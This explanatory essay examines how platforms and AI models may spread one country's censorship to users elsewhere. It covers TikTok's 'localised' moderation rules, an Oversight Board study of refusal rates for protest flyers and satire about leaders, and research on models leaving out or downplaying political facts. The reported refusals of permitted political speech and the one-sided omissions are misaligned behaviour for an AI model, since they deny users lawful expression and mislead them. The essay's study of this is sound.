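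TikTok's owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, did not deny that the guidelines had existed but called them outdated and no longer in use. It said it now took "localised approaches", with local moderators and local policies. That could be an improvement, since local moderators might have known that holding hands was legal. But the old rules were local too, so we can infer little from the word "localised" about whom the new ones protect.

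The next year, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organisation, found that TikTok was restricting hashtags such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" in several languages. The restrictions applied to users anywhere in the world, according to GCN's *TikTok is allegedly shadow-banning multiple LGBT+ hashtags around the world*. TikTok denied censorship and called its approach "localised", according to PinkNews' *TikTok admits it enacted a ‘shadow-ban’ censoring several LGBT+ hashtags* (2020). It also said that some of the restrictions were due to "relevant local laws", The Japan Times (2020) reported. If so, TikTok used language as a substitute for location and applied local rules to people in other countries.

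A picture of two men holding hands doesn't attack anyone, even if many people in a country dislike it. A platform that used local evidence only to judge whether a meme harms a group would have no reason to hide the picture. The law might still require the platform to hide it, and the platform would then have to obey, challenge the law or leave the country. If it obeys, geo-blocking at least confines the damage to that country, as long as the platform blocks no more than the law requires.

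### Do AI models spread local censorship?

AI models could apply one country's restrictions to users in other countries, even if no one has asked for this. To look for signs of it, the Oversight Board tested ten models from six companies in March for its July 2026 study, using requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board sent all its requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applies.

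When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. Some refusals mentioned local law. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer against the king. However, such explanations are not reliable, and the Board could not establish the cause of the difference. The models might have learned the pattern from their training data, or developers might have introduced it through safety training or deliberate restrictions.

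The gap did not appear in every kind of request. The models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion about a leader 41% of the time for both groups of countries. They refused almost all requests to justify or joke about violence, with little difference between the groups. Taiwan doesn't fit a simple theory that models follow each country's speech laws. It has strong protections for free speech, but the models refused requests for flyers and limericks about it more often than for any other free country.

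Refusal rates also differed widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the flyers and limericks about restrictive countries and 16% of those about freer ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of those about restrictive countries and none about freer ones, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none at all.

These results are only indirect evidence about moderation, since a model that won't write a limerick about the Thai king may still leave up one that somebody else wrote. A moderation system would also give the model a written policy, which the Board's requests did not include. The study did not test Muse Spark, the model Meta is switching to.

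Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against China's president or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but even it never refused one against Turkey's president. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that Meta's older model would have deleted jokes about him.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a model applies one country's restrictions to users everywhere. They could take one satirical meme, change only the leader's face and name, and ask the model whether each version breaks the same written policy. If the model removed the version about the Thai king and kept the one about the British king, it would be applying a Thai restriction to everyone. Removing the meme worldwide would be worse than geo-blocking it, because it would disappear even in countries where mocking the Thai king is legal.

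### A single rule has a home culture too

Using one rule everywhere doesn't solve this problem, because the rule will still reflect the standards of the place where it was written. According to Out's *TikTok Banned LGBTQ+ Content and Mocking Trump in Certain Countries*, there had been reports before the Guardian's on Turkey that TikTok's moderators had instructions to censor videos about Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and the banned religious group Falun Gong. These subjects are sensitive for the government in Beijing, where ByteDance has its headquarters. A global rule against mentioning them would apply a Chinese standard to all users, even though it treated them equally.

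American companies also have a home culture, which may partly explain why Facebook's worldwide ban on Holocaust denial did not cover denial of the Armenian genocide.

AI models show a similar pattern. Noels and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia by asking about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They looked for refusals and answers that left out or played down important facts. Every group of models censored some information, mostly in ways that suited the developer's domestic audience. A platform that uses one model to moderate memes worldwide may therefore be applying the sensitivities of the country where the model was made. Like the Board's study, this one examined what models write, not what they would delete.

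A practical advantage of geo-blocking over worldwide removal is that outsiders can more easily detect it. A journalist in Vienna can compare what she sees with what a colleague in Istanbul sees and ask the platform to explain the difference. When a meme is removed everywhere, outsiders can't make that comparison, so they depend on the company to disclose what it removed and who asked for it.
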